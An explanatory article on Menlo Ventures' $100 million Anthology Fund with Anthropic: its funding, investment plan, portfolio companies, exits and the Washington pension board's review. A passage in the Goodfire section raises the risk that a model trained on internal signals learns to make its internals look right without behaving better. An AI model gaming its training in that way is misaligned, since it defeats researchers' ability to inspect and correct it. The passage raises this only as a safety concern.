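# The Anthology Fund: Menlo Ventures and Anthropic's $100 million startup program

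## Menlo's investment in Anthropic and the launch of the fund, 2023 to July 2024

The Anthology Fund is a $100 million program through which Menlo Ventures, a California venture capital firm, invests in young artificial intelligence companies. Menlo launched it on July 17, 2024, in partnership with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Menlo provides the money, and Anthropic gives the startups free use of Claude and access to Anthropic staff. Menlo reserved the $100 million within its larger funds rather than creating a legally separate fund. Startups do not have to build on Claude to be accepted.

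Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario co-founded Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Anthropic's Claude is a family of language models that write text and code, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. When Menlo first invested in 2023, Anthropic had almost no revenue. By May 2026 its sales were running at more than $47 billion a year and investors valued it at $965 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic raises $65 billion at record $965 billion valuation* (2026). H. DuBose Montgomery, a 27-year-old engineer from Bell Labs, founded Menlo in 1976, and Menlo Ventures' *Menlo Turns 50 and Announces $3B in Fresh Capital* (2026) lists Uber, Roku and the drug company Gilead among the firm's early investments.

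### How a venture capital firm works

A venture capital firm invests mostly other people's money. Every few years it raises a fund from limited partners, which are institutions such as pension funds and university endowments. They commit a sum, and the firm draws on it as it finds companies to invest in. When one of those companies is sold or lists on the stock market (an "exit"), the limited partners get their money back and most of any profit. The firm keeps the rest of the profit and also charges an annual fee. One of Menlo's limited partners is the Washington State Investment Board, which invests public pension money. In a presentation to the board, Menlo Ventures (2025) put its total commitments since 1980 at $1.9 billion.

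Most of the companies in a venture fund disappoint. In *Seven years into Fund I*, the small venture firm Version One reported that almost half of the companies in its first fund sold for far less than investors had put in, and that outliers drove most of the returns. So a venture firm's results depend on whether it invests early, while shares are cheap, in the few startups that multiply in value.

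Startups sell shares in rounds. A pre-seed or seed round pays for a founding team and a first product, a Series A pays for turning the product into a business, and a Series B and later rounds pay for growth. In each round, a lead investor negotiates the price and usually invests the most, and other investors join on the same terms.

A startup that builds on Claude sends requests through Anthropic's application programming interface (API), and Anthropic bills it by the amount of text sent and generated. API credits are a prepaid balance against that bill. Unlike a cash investment, they buy no shares in the startup, and the startup cannot use them to pay salaries.

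### Menlo's path into Anthropic

Menlo first invested in Anthropic as a minor participant in its $450 million Series C, which Spark Capital led in May 2023. Anthropic's announcement named five investors and included Menlo only among the "others". *Spark Capital Leads Anthropic $450M Series C* (2023), a notice from Spark's lawyers, Gunderson Dettmer, mentions Menlo by name. Earlier that year, Clark had reported in *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation* that Spark was investing at that valuation, which excluded the new money.

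Menlo likes to describe its first investment in Anthropic as a gamble. Menlo Ventures' *Tripling Down on Anthropic* (2025) says the company was "pre-revenue and pre-launch in May 2023". That is nearly right, but Clark wrote that Anthropic had made "very little revenue", which implies it had some, and Anthropic's Series C announcement already presented Claude as a working assistant. The description better fits early 2023, the date Menlo gives for the investment elsewhere.

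Menlo was a small shareholder in Anthropic before it led the Series D. According to Forbes (2024), Anthropic had not planned to raise money at the end of 2023 and had told interested investors that it would rather wait until the second half of 2024. Menlo wanted a bigger stake before that larger round, so it offered to raise $750 million for Anthropic at a valuation of $18.4 billion, nearly four times the previous one.

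That sum was too large for Menlo to sensibly take from its ordinary funds, which have to spread their money over many companies, so it raised $500 million through a special purpose vehicle, a fund that buys shares in a single company. The other $250 million was to come from Menlo's own funds and from insiders. Some of the round was meant for others, including existing shareholders with a right to maintain their percentage, so Menlo's part was probably smaller than $750 million. *Menlo Ventures Sees IRR of 40%+ on Recent Funds* (Renbarger, 2026) puts Menlo's part at more than $500 million from the vehicle and the main funds together.

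Anthropic seems to have accepted Menlo's offer mostly because it was easy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, reportedly dislikes fundraising, and according to Forbes, one of the company's technical leaders told investors that leaving fundraising to Menlo gave Anthropic more time to code. The round also settled the terms of investments that Amazon and Google had promised. Some other investors were less pleased. One complained to Anthropic, which apologized and said it was too busy with demand for its product.

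The price drew doubts at the time. In *VCs Are Acting Strangely in OpenAI and Anthropic Deals*, Efrati calculated that a valuation of $15 billion or higher was at least 75 times annualized revenue, which implies sales of about $200 million a year at most. He could not see why a firm known for backing young startups would pay that much. Shawn Carolan, a Menlo managing partner, has since called the investment a "bet-the-firm moment" (The Next Web, *Menlo Ventures raises $3bn on the back of one Anthropic bet*, 2026). It paid off hugely, and Menlo's whole stake was worth about $14 billion by mid-2026, but that does not mean the doubts of early 2024 were unreasonable.

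Accounts differ on when the round closed. Renbarger dates it to July 2024, but The New York Times, in a February 2024 report excerpted in OODA Loop's *Inside the Funding Frenzy at Anthropic, One of A.I.'s Hottest Start-Ups*, wrote that Menlo was closing the deal that month. The February date is more credible because it was reported at the time. If it is right, Menlo launched the fund about five months after making the largest investment in its history.

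### The announcement of July 17, 2024

By then, investors needed more than money to get into a good AI startup. On the day of the launch, CNBC reported that funding for such companies had more than doubled in a quarter, to over $24 billion, and that venture firms were looking for ways to sweeten their offers. Menlo had a close relationship with a leading model developer, which most of its competitors lacked. Tim Tully, a Menlo partner, described the purpose in TechCrunch's *Menlo Ventures and Anthropic team up on a $100M AI fund* (2024), saying that the two companies could "see the ecosystem and find great companies".

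Menlo listed five areas of interest on its launch page, Menlo Ventures' *Powering AI Innovation*:

- AI infrastructure, meaning developer tools and the software that sits between a model and an application, for Claude "and other LLMs" (large language models).
- Novel applications in fields such as biology, healthcare, law, finance, supply chains and cybersecurity.
- Consumer products with a language model at their core.
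- Trust and safety tooling, with the condition that it be profitable as well as useful for deploying AI responsibly.
- Uses that benefit society, such as new forms of education, job creation and tools for accessibility.

Almost any AI startup would seem to fit at least one of the five areas, and Menlo added that it would back exceptional ideas in any sector, so the list describes the partners' interests more than it limits what the fund would back.

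The launch page names six investors from Menlo: Tully, Matt Murphy, Joff Redfern, Amy Wu, Deedy Das and Venky Ganesan. Murphy, who had led Menlo's first investment in Anthropic, also leads the fund. The page also names two executives from Anthropic, Daniela Amodei, the president, and Mike Krieger, then chief product officer.

Menlo invests from $100,000 upward, leading some rounds and joining others. When it leads, it expects to stay with the company for seven to ten years. It also offers desks in its offices and help with building the business. Each startup gets $25,000 in credits from Anthropic, along with advice from its developer relations staff, quarterly sessions with its leaders and demo days twice a year. Amodei told CNBC that the cost of getting started in AI can deter founders, and that the credits were meant to cover it. In return, Anthropic wanted feedback from developers to help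 it improve its products.

Anthropic takes no financial stake in the startups, as CNBC and Verdict (2024) both reported, and it called the fund "a $100 million initiative financed by Menlo". Some headlines nevertheless credited the fund to Anthropic, the better-known partner, including ITPro's *Anthropic just launched a $100 million investment fund for AI startups*. MediaPost's *Menlo Ventures Forms $100M AI Fund, Takes Page From 2008 Apple Deal* is more accurate. The confusion is understandable, since Anthropic's post opens with the words "We're launching the Anthology Fund" and Menlo chose the name partly because it echoes Anthropic's.

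A second mistake is to treat using Claude as a condition of funding. Verdict reported that the fund would back startups that use Claude to develop their products, but Menlo Ventures says in the Q&A on its launch page that startups don't have to use it. Menlo assumed that good developers would choose the best model, which it judged to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet "as of June 20, 2024". The partners' own wording again makes this mistake easy. Anthropic wrote of startups "innovating broadly with Anthropic technology", and Menlo later described them as building on Claude's models.

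### The iFund as a model

Murphy took the idea from the iFund, which he had run at his previous employer, the venture firm Kleiner Perkins. In March 2008, about nine months after the first iPhone went on sale, Apple was opening the phone to outside developers. Steve Jobs brought the Kleiner partner John Doerr on stage to announce the fund, which had $100 million for companies building iPhone applications. Kleiner managed the money and Apple promised "market insight and support", according to MacTech's *KPCB launches $100 million iFund for iPhone app developers* (2008).

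The Anthology Fund also resembles the iFund in its accounting. According to PE Week's 2010 article *KP doubles down on iFund*, Murphy said in 2008 that the iFund was an allocation raised from Kleiner's existing limited partners, not a formal fund. By 2010 Kleiner had doubled the iFund to $200 million for the launch of the iPad. Doerr called the second $100 million "new money", but PE Week could find no regulatory filing for it, and one of Kleiner's limited partners had not heard of any fundraising.

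Murphy received 1,500 pitches within weeks of the launch, according to *KPs iFund deluged with pitches* (Aragon, 2008). By September 2010 he had received 6,000 and accepted 14, according to a USA Today feature, *There's a fund for that* (2010). The 14 included the music-recognition app Shazam, the magazine app Flipboard, the shopping app Shopkick and the games maker ngmoco. Over the life of an investment, Kleiner typically put $8 million to $10 million into a company it helped to seed and ended up with about a third of the shares. Five of the companies were profitable, Murphy said, though none had yet brought a big sale.

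The next month, the Japanese games company DeNA agreed to buy ngmoco for $403 million, "one of the most lucrative exits ever for an iPhone app developer" according to Xconomy's *DeNA to Buy Ngmoco for $403M*. SiliconANGLE's *DeNA Acquires Ngmoco, Expanding West to the US* (2010) reported that about $100 million of that depended on ngmoco's later performance. InvestorPlace's *New Kleiner Social Media Fund Finds Partners in Facebook, Zynga* reported that Kleiner turned $10 million into $100 million on the deal. That figure is rough but plausible, since a third of the $300 million due at once would be $100 million.

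Murphy, who had managed the iFund, told CNBC in 2024 that it had been "wildly successful". It had at least one clear win as an investment, but its overall performance is hard to establish because Kleiner never ran it as a fund with its own returns. Kleiner's wider record of early-stage investing in those years does not help his case. Marinova (2019), in *How the Kleiner Perkins Empire Fell*, describes a decade in which the firm kept missing the best young companies. The fund it raised in 2010 doubled its investors' money, while a Benchmark fund of similar age returned 25 times what its investors put in. She mentions some early-stage successes at Kleiner, such as the thermostat maker Nest, but does not include the iFund among them. This evidence is indirect, since the iFund began two years before the 2010 fund.

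Murphy's stated reason, however, had little to do with returns. He said the iFund gave Apple "a lens into a whole set of early developers" and gave the developers a view of Apple's plans. Some evidence supports this. In 2010 he compared his line to Apple to the police commissioner's hotline to Batman, and in 2024 he was still promising founders a "bat phone." Apple also suggested investments to Kleiner. It recommended Shazam, and Jobs proposed another investment by email. But Apple's vice president of marketing, Greg Joswiak, insisted in *There's a fund for that* that iFund companies got no better treatment than anyone else, and Flipboard's founder said that Apple's developer relations team would talk to any developer. Apple probably did not need the iFund either, since the App Store already held 250,000 apps and most developers paid for their own work.

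Anthropic has less control over startups that use Claude than Apple had over iPhone developers. An iPhone app could reach ordinary customers only through Apple's store, where Apple kept 30 percent of sales. A startup that replaces Claude with a model from OpenAI or Google has to rework its prompts and repeat its tests, but it keeps all its customers, who may not notice the change. Many products already send requests to several companies' models and pick whichever suits the task.

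AppleInsider's *Majority of iFund startups now also developing for Android* reported that 13 of the 16 iFund companies had added Google's rival Android system to their plans by April 2011. This did Apple little harm, because the companies stayed on the iPhone and kept paying its commission. Anthropic lacks that protection, because it earns nothing when a request goes to another model.

Anthropic's partner had less reason than Apple's to want a rival to succeed. Doerr, who launched the iFund with Jobs, was an early investor in Google and sat on its board, so he had reason to be content if Android did well. Menlo had no comparable stake in a rival to Claude. It had just put more money into Anthropic than into any other company in its history, and if the startups it backed became paying customers of Anthropic, it stood to gain from its stakes in both.

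## Where the $100 million comes from and how it is invested

According to Menlo's slides, the $100 million comes mainly from two of its funds, Menlo Ventures XVI and Menlo Ventures XVII. Menlo called the Anthology Fund a "carveout", a sum set aside for one purpose inside a larger fund. The slides date from September 2025, when Menlo asked the Washington State Investment Board to invest in its next two funds. At the launch, neither partner had explained which of Menlo's funds would supply the money.

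A pension fund that invests in Fund XVI therefore owns a small part of all of Fund XVI's investments, including those in Anthology companies. Its gains and losses on the Anthology companies are combined with those on the other investments. Menlo's slides give returns for its funds but not for the carve-out, a problem that also applies to the iFund.

Menlo closed its previous raise, of $1.35 billion, in November 2023, according to *Menlo Ventures Raises $3 Billion for AI* (2026), a notice from Menlo's lawyers at Cooley. Fund XVI presumably dates from then, but Menlo was still collecting commitments for Fund XVII in September 2025. If Menlo always meant to use both funds, it had not yet raised part of the $100 million it advertised in July 2024. That was a modest risk for a firm with Menlo's history, and the $100 million is best understood as a budget for several years of investing.

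The budget is also small by Menlo's standards. The Washington State Investment Board's *Private Markets Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) list fundraising targets of $650 million for Fund XVII and $850 million for Inflection IV, a companion fund for later rounds. Menlo Ventures announced in June 2026 that it had raised $3 billion for the two together. Even if Fund XVII had only reached its target and supplied the whole $100 million, the carve-out would have taken about 15 percent of it. Menlo has not published the actual split.

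### The planned division

The slides also show how Menlo planned to divide the money. The last column below is the sum reserved for each stage divided by the planned number of investments.

| Stage | Money reserved | Planned investments | Size of each | Target ownership | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $20 million | 35–40 | $300,000–1 million | 1–10% | $500,000–570,000 |
| Seed | $40 million | 7–10 | $2–5 million | 15% | $4–5.7 million |
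| Series A and B | $40 million | 2–3 | $10–15 million | 15% | $13.3–20 million |
| Total | $100 million | 44–53 | | | |

To spend everything within its limits, Menlo has to make at least eight seed investments and three Series A or B investments, one more of each than the low end of its ranges. Seven seed investments would have to average $5.7 million to use up their $40 million, which is above Menlo's ceiling of $5 million. Two Series A or B investments would have to average $20 million, and the ceiling for those is $15 million.

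Roughly four out of five planned investments are pre-seed, but they get only a fifth of the money. The other $80 million goes into 9 to 13 investments. There could be fewer companies than investments, because Menlo may back a startup at pre-seed and again at a later stage.

The 15 percent target limits the valuations Menlo can accept. A $15 million investment buys 15 percent of a company only if the company is worth no more than $100 million, including the new money. For a $5 million seed investment, the limit is about $33 million. If a startup is valued above the limit, Menlo has to accept a smaller share or invest more than planned.

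The pre-seed investments are too small to matter much to Menlo's returns by themselves. Suppose Menlo pays $500,000 for 5 percent of a startup that later sells for $1 billion, which very few startups do. Menlo's shares would bring in $50 million, or less if later funding rounds had diluted them. That is a hundred times the investment but under 8 percent of a $650 million fund.

Menlo uses the small investments mainly to get into a position to invest more. Deedy Das, the Menlo investor who helps lead the fund, explained this in July 2025 on TBPN, a technology talk show. An investor who wants to lead a round has to compete with many others and may have only two or three weeks to judge the founders. A small investor gets in more easily, and by the next round has known the founders for six to eight months. Das said Menlo decided at the start to measure success by whether the small investments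 "graduate" to ones that bring real ownership.

Menlo Ventures also wanted to invest faster than its traditional model allows, it wrote in *Inside Anthology Day* (2025). Most first investments at the time were below $1.5 million, and Menlo had just invested $15 million to raise its stake in one company. If that $15 million came from the money reserved for Series A and B, one company received more than a third of the reserve.

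The $100 million is hard to track because Menlo can pay for a later round from that reserve, from the rest of the same fund or from an Inflection fund, and it has not explained which of these it counts. By June 2026 Menlo had backed more than 60 companies through the program, more than planned. The Cryptonomist's *From $750M to $14B* (2026) put the amount invested at about $250 million. That figure deserves little weight, because it comes from an unnamed source and the article was produced with the help of AI. If it is right, either Menlo has enlarged the reserve or the figure includes later rounds that its main funds paid for. The second seems more likely, since Menlo was still calling Anthology a $100 million fund in late 2025.

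### Applying, and what founders get

Founders can apply online at any time, and Menlo Ventures tells them to expect a response within two weeks. Those who advance meet the investment team. Menlo then does due diligence on the business and the people behind it before making a decision. It prefers companies based in the United States but will back exceptional ones elsewhere. Founders it turns down can apply again, preferably after at least three months.

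Menlo Ventures' *Unveiling the First Cohort of Anthology Fund-Backed AI Startups* (2024) introduced 18 companies that the firm had picked from "thousands of applications", so fewer than one in a hundred applicants succeeded. The rate may be even lower for founders who only filled in the application form, since the launch page also invited founders to email Menlo's partners directly.

The Anthology Fund is less structured than a startup accelerator, although Menlo speaks of "cohorts" and "batches", words that accelerators use for groups of companies that go through a course together. The fund has no standard price, and Menlo negotiates each investment separately. After a small first investment, Menlo usually hopes to lead the next round if the product is selling. This can let founders raise more money without a formal search for investors.

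The free credits have grown since the launch. By August 2025 the offer was $30,000 from Anthropic and $100,000 from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, according to Menlo Ventures' *Q2 2025 Update from the Anthology Fund* (2025). The slides for the Washington board, from September 2025, still list the old figure of $25,000, probably because nobody had updated them.

The credits cost Anthropic very little. If each of the 53 investments in the plan went to a different company, credits of $30,000 apiece would come to about $1.6 million at the prices Anthropic charges its customers. Das called the credits "a nice to have" on TBPN and said that strong companies can find them elsewhere. He said founders most want to know what the AI labs are working on and how to plan around it.

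Menlo tries to meet that demand mostly with events. At a gathering at Anthropic's headquarters in the spring of 2025, Anthropic engineers showed founders how to use Claude Code, the company's programming tool, discussed which designs for AI agents work, and gave the founders early access to something unreleased. In September, 60 founders came to Menlo's San Francisco office to hear from four Anthropic employees, including co-founder Ben Mann and Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code.

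The slides for the Washington board go further, offering startups early access to Anthropic's product plans and "likely early versions of models". Some of this is hard to get elsewhere, unlike the credits or the part-time desks in Menlo's offices. But Menlo has not explained how much Anthropic shares of its plans, or whether every company in the fund gets the same access.

### Three kinds of investment

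In August 2025 Menlo Ventures gave a more useful guide to its choices than the five areas of interest from the launch. It named three kinds of investment:

- First investments, at pre-seed, in very talented founders who are building in AI.
- Seed and Series A investments, in which Menlo either leads the round or contributes a smaller amount.
- Supporting investments in companies "with strategic benefit to Anthropic".

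Only the last of these depends on Anthropic. Menlo did not define "strategic benefit", which could cover a supplier, a large customer or a company whose research Anthropic finds useful. "Supporting" implies that someone else leads the round and that Menlo's share is small.

The same update repeats that startups don't have to use Claude, but it adds a condition that wasn't in the 2024 Q&A. Startups must have "some key alignment with Anthropic" and with Menlo's view of how the AI industry will grow. A founder who builds on a competitor's model can still qualify, and Das said on TBPN that some Anthology companies use no language model at all. The condition is so vague that Menlo could probably use it to accept or reject almost any AI startup.

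Two months later, *Q3 2025 Anthology Fund Update* (Das, 2025) gave a different list: exceptional founders at pre-seed and seed, startups with a "strategic partnership" with Anthropic, and companies with new uses for Claude. Using Claude had become a reason to invest, though it was still not a requirement. These lists come from blog posts, not formal rules, so the change in wording may not reflect any change in practice.

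Investing for Anthropic's benefit is in tension with Das's reason for having Menlo run the fund. He argued that people who run a company's in-house investment fund usually get no share of the profits, so they tend to back startups that help the parent company. His example was the workplace chat company Slack, whose fund invested in many makers of Slack add-ons. This helped Slack, but he thought a lot of them were not real businesses. With Menlo in charge, he said, the Anthology Fund could seek real returns and also help the wider AI industry. His argument is convincing for most of the portfolio but weaker for companies that Menlo backs because they are useful to Anthropic, although Menlo's large stake in Anthropic gives it a financial reason to back them.

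### The Washington board's review

The Washington State Investment Board was a major investor in Menlo's funds up to Fund XVI, so it owned part of the Anthology companies. It had also paid $80 million into two of Menlo's special purpose vehicles for Anthropic shares, and that investment was worth $128 million by the end of June 2025.

Matt Murphy and Venky Ganesan of Menlo appeared before the Washington State Investment Board's private markets committee on September 4, 2025. The board's staff praised the Anthology Fund, calling it "exclusive" and crediting it with bringing Menlo investments that other firms don't see. Committee members then asked about the partnership and Anthropic's involvement. According to the board's one-sentence summary of the answer, Menlo and Anthropic help each other find possible investments, share information and contacts, and work together in the industry. This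 suggests that Anthropic refers some startups to Menlo, but the summary doesn't specify how many or what information the two companies share.

Albourne, the board's consultant, liked the Anthology Fund but recommended monitoring it "to ensure alignment with Menlo's core strategy". The minutes don't include a reason, but it may have been the number of small investments Menlo planned. Menlo has traditionally made its money by owning large shares of a few companies, and every small investment takes up some of the partners' time. Fund XVII as a whole is meant to make 30 to 40 investments, according to Connect Money's *Washington State Investment Board Commits $1.6B Across Private Markets*. The Anthology plan has more investments than that, from less than a sixth of the money Menlo was seeking for Fund XVII.

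Albourne's praise of the fund for "expanding into larger opportunities" is harder to understand, because most of the planned investments are $1 million or less. Perhaps Albourne was thinking of the larger rounds that are supposed to follow.

The advice had no visible effect on the decision. The committee voted unanimously to recommend $175 million for Fund XVII, the full amount staff had proposed, and attached no condition about the Anthology Fund. It also recommended up to $200 million for Inflection IV, less than the $225 million that staff had requested and Connect Money later reported.

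### Anthropic's say in the choice of companies

No contract between Menlo and Anthropic appears in Menlo's slides, the board's minutes, the launch announcements or the later updates. Some agreement probably exists, given the credits, the shared branding and the word "exclusive". But it is unclear whether Anthropic has promised not to set up a similar program with another venture firm, whether it sees the applications, and whether it can block an investment.

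The best evidence on the last point comes from Das. When the hosts of TBPN asked whether Menlo had to avoid startups that might compete with Anthropic, he said the question had very rarely come up. In one case, a startup was taking a different approach to building AI models, and Menlo asked Anthropic, apparently Dario Amodei himself, who did not mind. Das said that Anthropic would care only about something it was already betting on heavily, and that the fund had never run into a conflict.

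So Anthropic had at least an informal chance to object to one investment, and Menlo wanted its approval before going ahead. "Obviously, you don't wanna bite that hand," Das said. He did not say what Menlo would have done if Anthropic had objected.

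## The companies backed, December 2024 to 2026

Menlo introduced the fund's first 18 companies on December 18, 2024, five months after the launch. According to AIwire's *Menlo Ventures Announces Cohort Backed by $100M Anthology Fund* (2024), Menlo named ten of them and described the other eight as "stealth" startups, meaning they were not ready to publicize their work. Menlo has since given only rounded counts: more than 20 companies in April 2025, more than 30 in August, more than 45 in October and more than 60 in June 2026. Twelve joined in the third quarter of 2025, and Das wrote that their founders included physicists from the team that discovered the Higgs boson.

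Menlo has backed more than 60 companies, exceeding its plan for 44 to 53 investments even before counting repeat investments in the same company. The extra investments may not have cost much, since ten more pre-seed investments of the planned average size would total less than $6 million.

In the text of its announcements and updates, Menlo names 21 of the companies, about a third of the total.

| Field | Companies |
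|---|---|
| Coding and developer tools | All Hands AI, Clerk, Graphite |
| Access to models and computing power | OpenRouter, Prime Intellect |
| AI research | Goodfire, Ndea |
| Staff and data for AI labs | Mercor, Turing |
| Drug discovery | Chai Discovery |
| Healthcare | Brellium, New Lantern |
| Finance, tax and compliance | Abacus, Accordance, Crosswise, Fintool |
| Customer feedback and data analysis | BeHeard, WisdomAI |
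| Consumer products and dictation | Alma, Wispr Flow |
| Security | Astrix |

The 21 named companies probably look better than the rest, because Menlo chooses which to name and has a reason to pick successful ones. They only partly match the fields Daniela Amodei singled out in Anthropic's launch announcement, which were healthcare, legal services, education, energy, infrastructure and scientific research. None of the 21 works mainly in law, education or energy, while four sell to people who deal with money, tax or financial rules.

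### The products and the models behind them

Graphite has the best-documented connection to Claude. It helps programmers with code review, in which they check each other's changes before those changes go into a product. Its AI reviewer points out bugs in a proposed change and suggests fixes. Anthropic's *Graphite speeds up code review by 40x with Claude* describes how Graphite chose its model. The company tried AI review in early 2023, but users got confident reports of bugs that did not exist. It then tested the leading models on 500 proposed changes, including some with known bugs that experienced engineers had trouble spotting, and found only Claude good enough. Anthropic's staff advised on the tests and raised Graphite's usage limits when demand surged at the product's launch in October 2024.

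That account is advertising, but its dates are useful. Menlo joined Graphite's $52 million Series B through the Anthology Fund in March 2025. Graphite said Accel led the round. Graphite's reviewer had been running on Claude for months by then, so Menlo was investing in a company that was already an Anthropic customer.

All Hands AI makes an open-source coding agent, a program that works through software tasks with little supervision. In April 2025, Menlo Ventures said the agent led benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests whether an AI system can fix real bugs from public software projects. Users can run the agent on Claude or another company's model.

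OpenRouter is even less tied to Claude. It gives developers a single connection to models from many companies, so they can switch between them by changing a line of code. In April 2025 it was handling more than two trillion tokens a month (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic earns money when customers pick Claude, as OpenAI does when they pick a GPT model. Prime Intellect, which rents out computing power for AI, goes further and trains its own open models.

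Several other companies build their own models rather than buying access to them. Chai Discovery trains models for drug discovery, which work with molecules and so do not compete with Claude. Ndea, a research lab, might compete with Claude one day. It wants to combine the pattern recognition of today's AI with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that explains the examples it has seen. Ndea may be the startup that Menlo checked with Anthropic about before backing, although other companies in the portfolio might also fit Das's description.

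Mercor and Turing have a different relationship with Anthropic because they sell to AI labs. Mercor began with software that predicts how well a candidate will do a job, and now recruits experts in large numbers to produce training data for language models. Turing supplies labs with staff, data and tools. Menlo makes some investments for their "strategic benefit to Anthropic", and suppliers like these are plausible examples.

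Most of the remaining companies make the kinds of applications that the launch announcement led people to expect. Brellium checks patients' medical charts, New Lantern speeds up the work of radiologists, and Crosswise manages compliance for banks. Accordance and Abacus both sell AI to tax professionals, so Menlo may have backed two competitors. Alma is a nutrition app, and Wispr Flow turns speech into text. Menlo's descriptions rarely mention which model a product uses, so it is impossible to count how many of these companies pay Anthropic.

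### Goodfire

Goodfire is the fund's main contribution to AI safety and the first company in which Menlo followed a small investment with a large one. It works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model and why it produces its outputs. Eric Ho, the chief executive, started it in 2024 with Dan Balsam, who had led AI at Ho's previous company, and Tom McGrath, who had co-founded the interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

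A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them many times before it produces a word. A single number rarely stands for a single idea, so people can't understand the lists just by reading them. To interpret them, researchers often train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a small number of active "features". Many features match something a person can recognize, such as a topic or tone. Researchers can then strengthen or weaken a feature and see how the model's behavior changes. Lee Sharkey, one of this method's pioneers, joined Goodfire, which built a platform called Ember to give customers this kind of access to a model's internals.

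The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, but Anthropic's API gives customers only Claude's text. Goodfire has therefore done much of its public work on other models, including R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Evo 2, a DNA model it studied with the Arc Institute.

Menlo first invested in Goodfire's seed round, alongside Lightspeed Venture Partners. It then led the next round, a $50 million Series A announced on April 17, 2025. Goodfire's *Customer Stories* gave its total funding after the Series A as $59 million, so the company had raised about $9 million before that round. In Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025), Das called Goodfire the first company to "graduate" from the Anthology Fund and said that he was joining its board.

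The $15 million that Menlo had just invested in an unnamed company must therefore have gone to Goodfire. If that money had bought Menlo's usual target of 15 percent, the whole $50 million round would have bought half the company. Founders hardly ever sell that much in a Series A, so Menlo probably accepted a smaller share.

Anthropic bought shares in the same round, separately from the fund. Menlo described this as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors without giving an amount. Dario Amodei said in a statement that interpretability was "among the best bets" for making AI models understandable and steerable. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire had started OpenAI's interpretability team with Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, so Anthropic would probably have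 known about Goodfire without Menlo's help.

In February 2026 Goodfire raised a $150 million Series B that valued it at $1.25 billion. B Capital led the round and Menlo took part. The investor list in Goodfire's post *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* does not name Anthropic, but it ends with "and others". The post also reports that Goodfire and Prima Mente, which had built a model of how genes switch on and off, found a new class of biological signs of Alzheimer's disease by studying what the model had learned. It says Goodfire also halved the rate at which a language model made things up by using signals from inside the model to guide its training.

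The training result is more relevant to safety, but a model rewarded for how its internals look might learn to make them look right without behaving any better. Researchers would then be less able to check the model from the inside, which is a large part of why interpretability matters for safety. Goodfire also sells to companies that want better products or scientific discoveries, so only part of the money it has raised pays for safety research.

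### Safety's share of the portfolio

Menlo made "trust and safety tooling" one of its five areas of interest in 2024. Of the 21 companies it has named, only Goodfire does research aimed at understanding or controlling AI models themselves.

Astrix, the next closest, protects what the security industry calls non-human identities, meaning the keys, tokens and service accounts that let one program log in to another. Its founders, Jackson and Gour, wrote in *A New Chapter* (2026) that they started the company because businesses were protecting these credentials badly. This is ordinary computer security, but it has become more relevant to AI because agents use the same credentials. Limiting what an agent can reach also limits the damage it can do, but Astrix does nothing to make the agent itself more trustworthy.

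Astrix would probably count as a safety company under Menlo's loose definition, which covers tools for deploying AI responsibly, and that would bring the total to two. Graphite's reviewer catches security flaws in code, and Brellium and Crosswise help their customers follow rules, but neither task is AI safety in the usual sense. Some of the roughly 40 unnamed companies may also work on safety.

Safety looks more important when measured in money. Menlo's $15 million investment in Goodfire equals 15 percent of the Anthology budget, though Menlo may not have paid it from that budget. Even so, the money went to a single company, and Menlo has described no plan to reserve any of the $100 million for safety.

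### Three sales

In June 2026 Menlo Ventures counted three exits from the fund, all of them sales to larger companies.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, announced in December 2025 that it was buying Graphite for cash and shares. The companies did not disclose the price, but a source told Axios (2025) that it was "way over" Graphite's last valuation of around $290 million. If that valuation came from the round Menlo had joined nine months earlier, Menlo made a quick profit. Cursor was worth $29.3 billion at the time, according to *Cursor acquires code review startup Graphite as AI coding competition heats up* (Nolan, 2025). SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion in August 2026, according to *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026), so any Cursor shares that Menlo received and kept would have roughly doubled in value.

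SpaceX wanted Cursor to strengthen its AI business, xAI, according to *SpaceX is buying AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (Bonifacic, 2026). So Graphite, which Anthropic had presented as a model customer, now belongs to SpaceX, the owner of an Anthropic competitor.

Microsoft bought Fintool in 2026, about a year after Menlo invested at the seed stage. Fintool's agents read company filings and earnings call transcripts for investors, and a later version could build financial models in Excel. Neowin's *Microsoft acquires Fintool to supercharge Excel with financial AI agents* reported that Microsoft had not formally announced the deal or disclosed its terms, and that Fintool's team would work on Microsoft's Office products. Without a price, outsiders can't tell whether the deal was a success for investors or mainly a way for Microsoft to hire the team.

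Cisco announced on May 4, 2026 that it intended to buy Astrix. Calcalist's *Cisco acquires AI security startup Astrix for $400 million* put the price at about $400 million and prematurely called the purchase complete. Menlo still listed it as pending on June 23. Cisco (2026) later confirmed that the deal closed in the quarter ending July 25, so all three sales have now gone through.

Astrix had raised $85 million in total, according to CRN's *Cisco To Acquire Astrix To Boost Identity Security For AI Agents*, so a price of $400 million should have left its investors with a good profit. Menlo has not published the size of its stake, but if it had owned its target stake of 15 percent, it would have received about $60 million, more than half of the Anthology budget.

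CRN and Calcalist describe Anthropic as an investor in Astrix, and Nolan describes it as a backer of Graphite. These descriptions probably refer to Menlo's investments through the Anthology Fund. Graphite named Menlo as the investor, and Astrix was already in the portfolio in December 2024, four months before the Goodfire round that Menlo called Anthropic's first direct investment.

### The graduation claim and the missing returns

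In October 2025 Das wrote that Anthology companies were raising later funding rounds at "nearly 2–3x" the rate of other companies over the same period. He did not give the rate or say which other companies he meant. AI startups were raising money unusually easily in 2025, so a comparison with startups in general would favor almost any AI portfolio.

The number of companies was also small. Menlo had backed just over 20 by April 2025, so only about that many had been in the portfolio for six months when Das made the claim. If 15 percent of similar startups raise another round within six months, three out of 20 would do so at the normal rate and six to nine at two or three times that rate, a difference of three to six companies.

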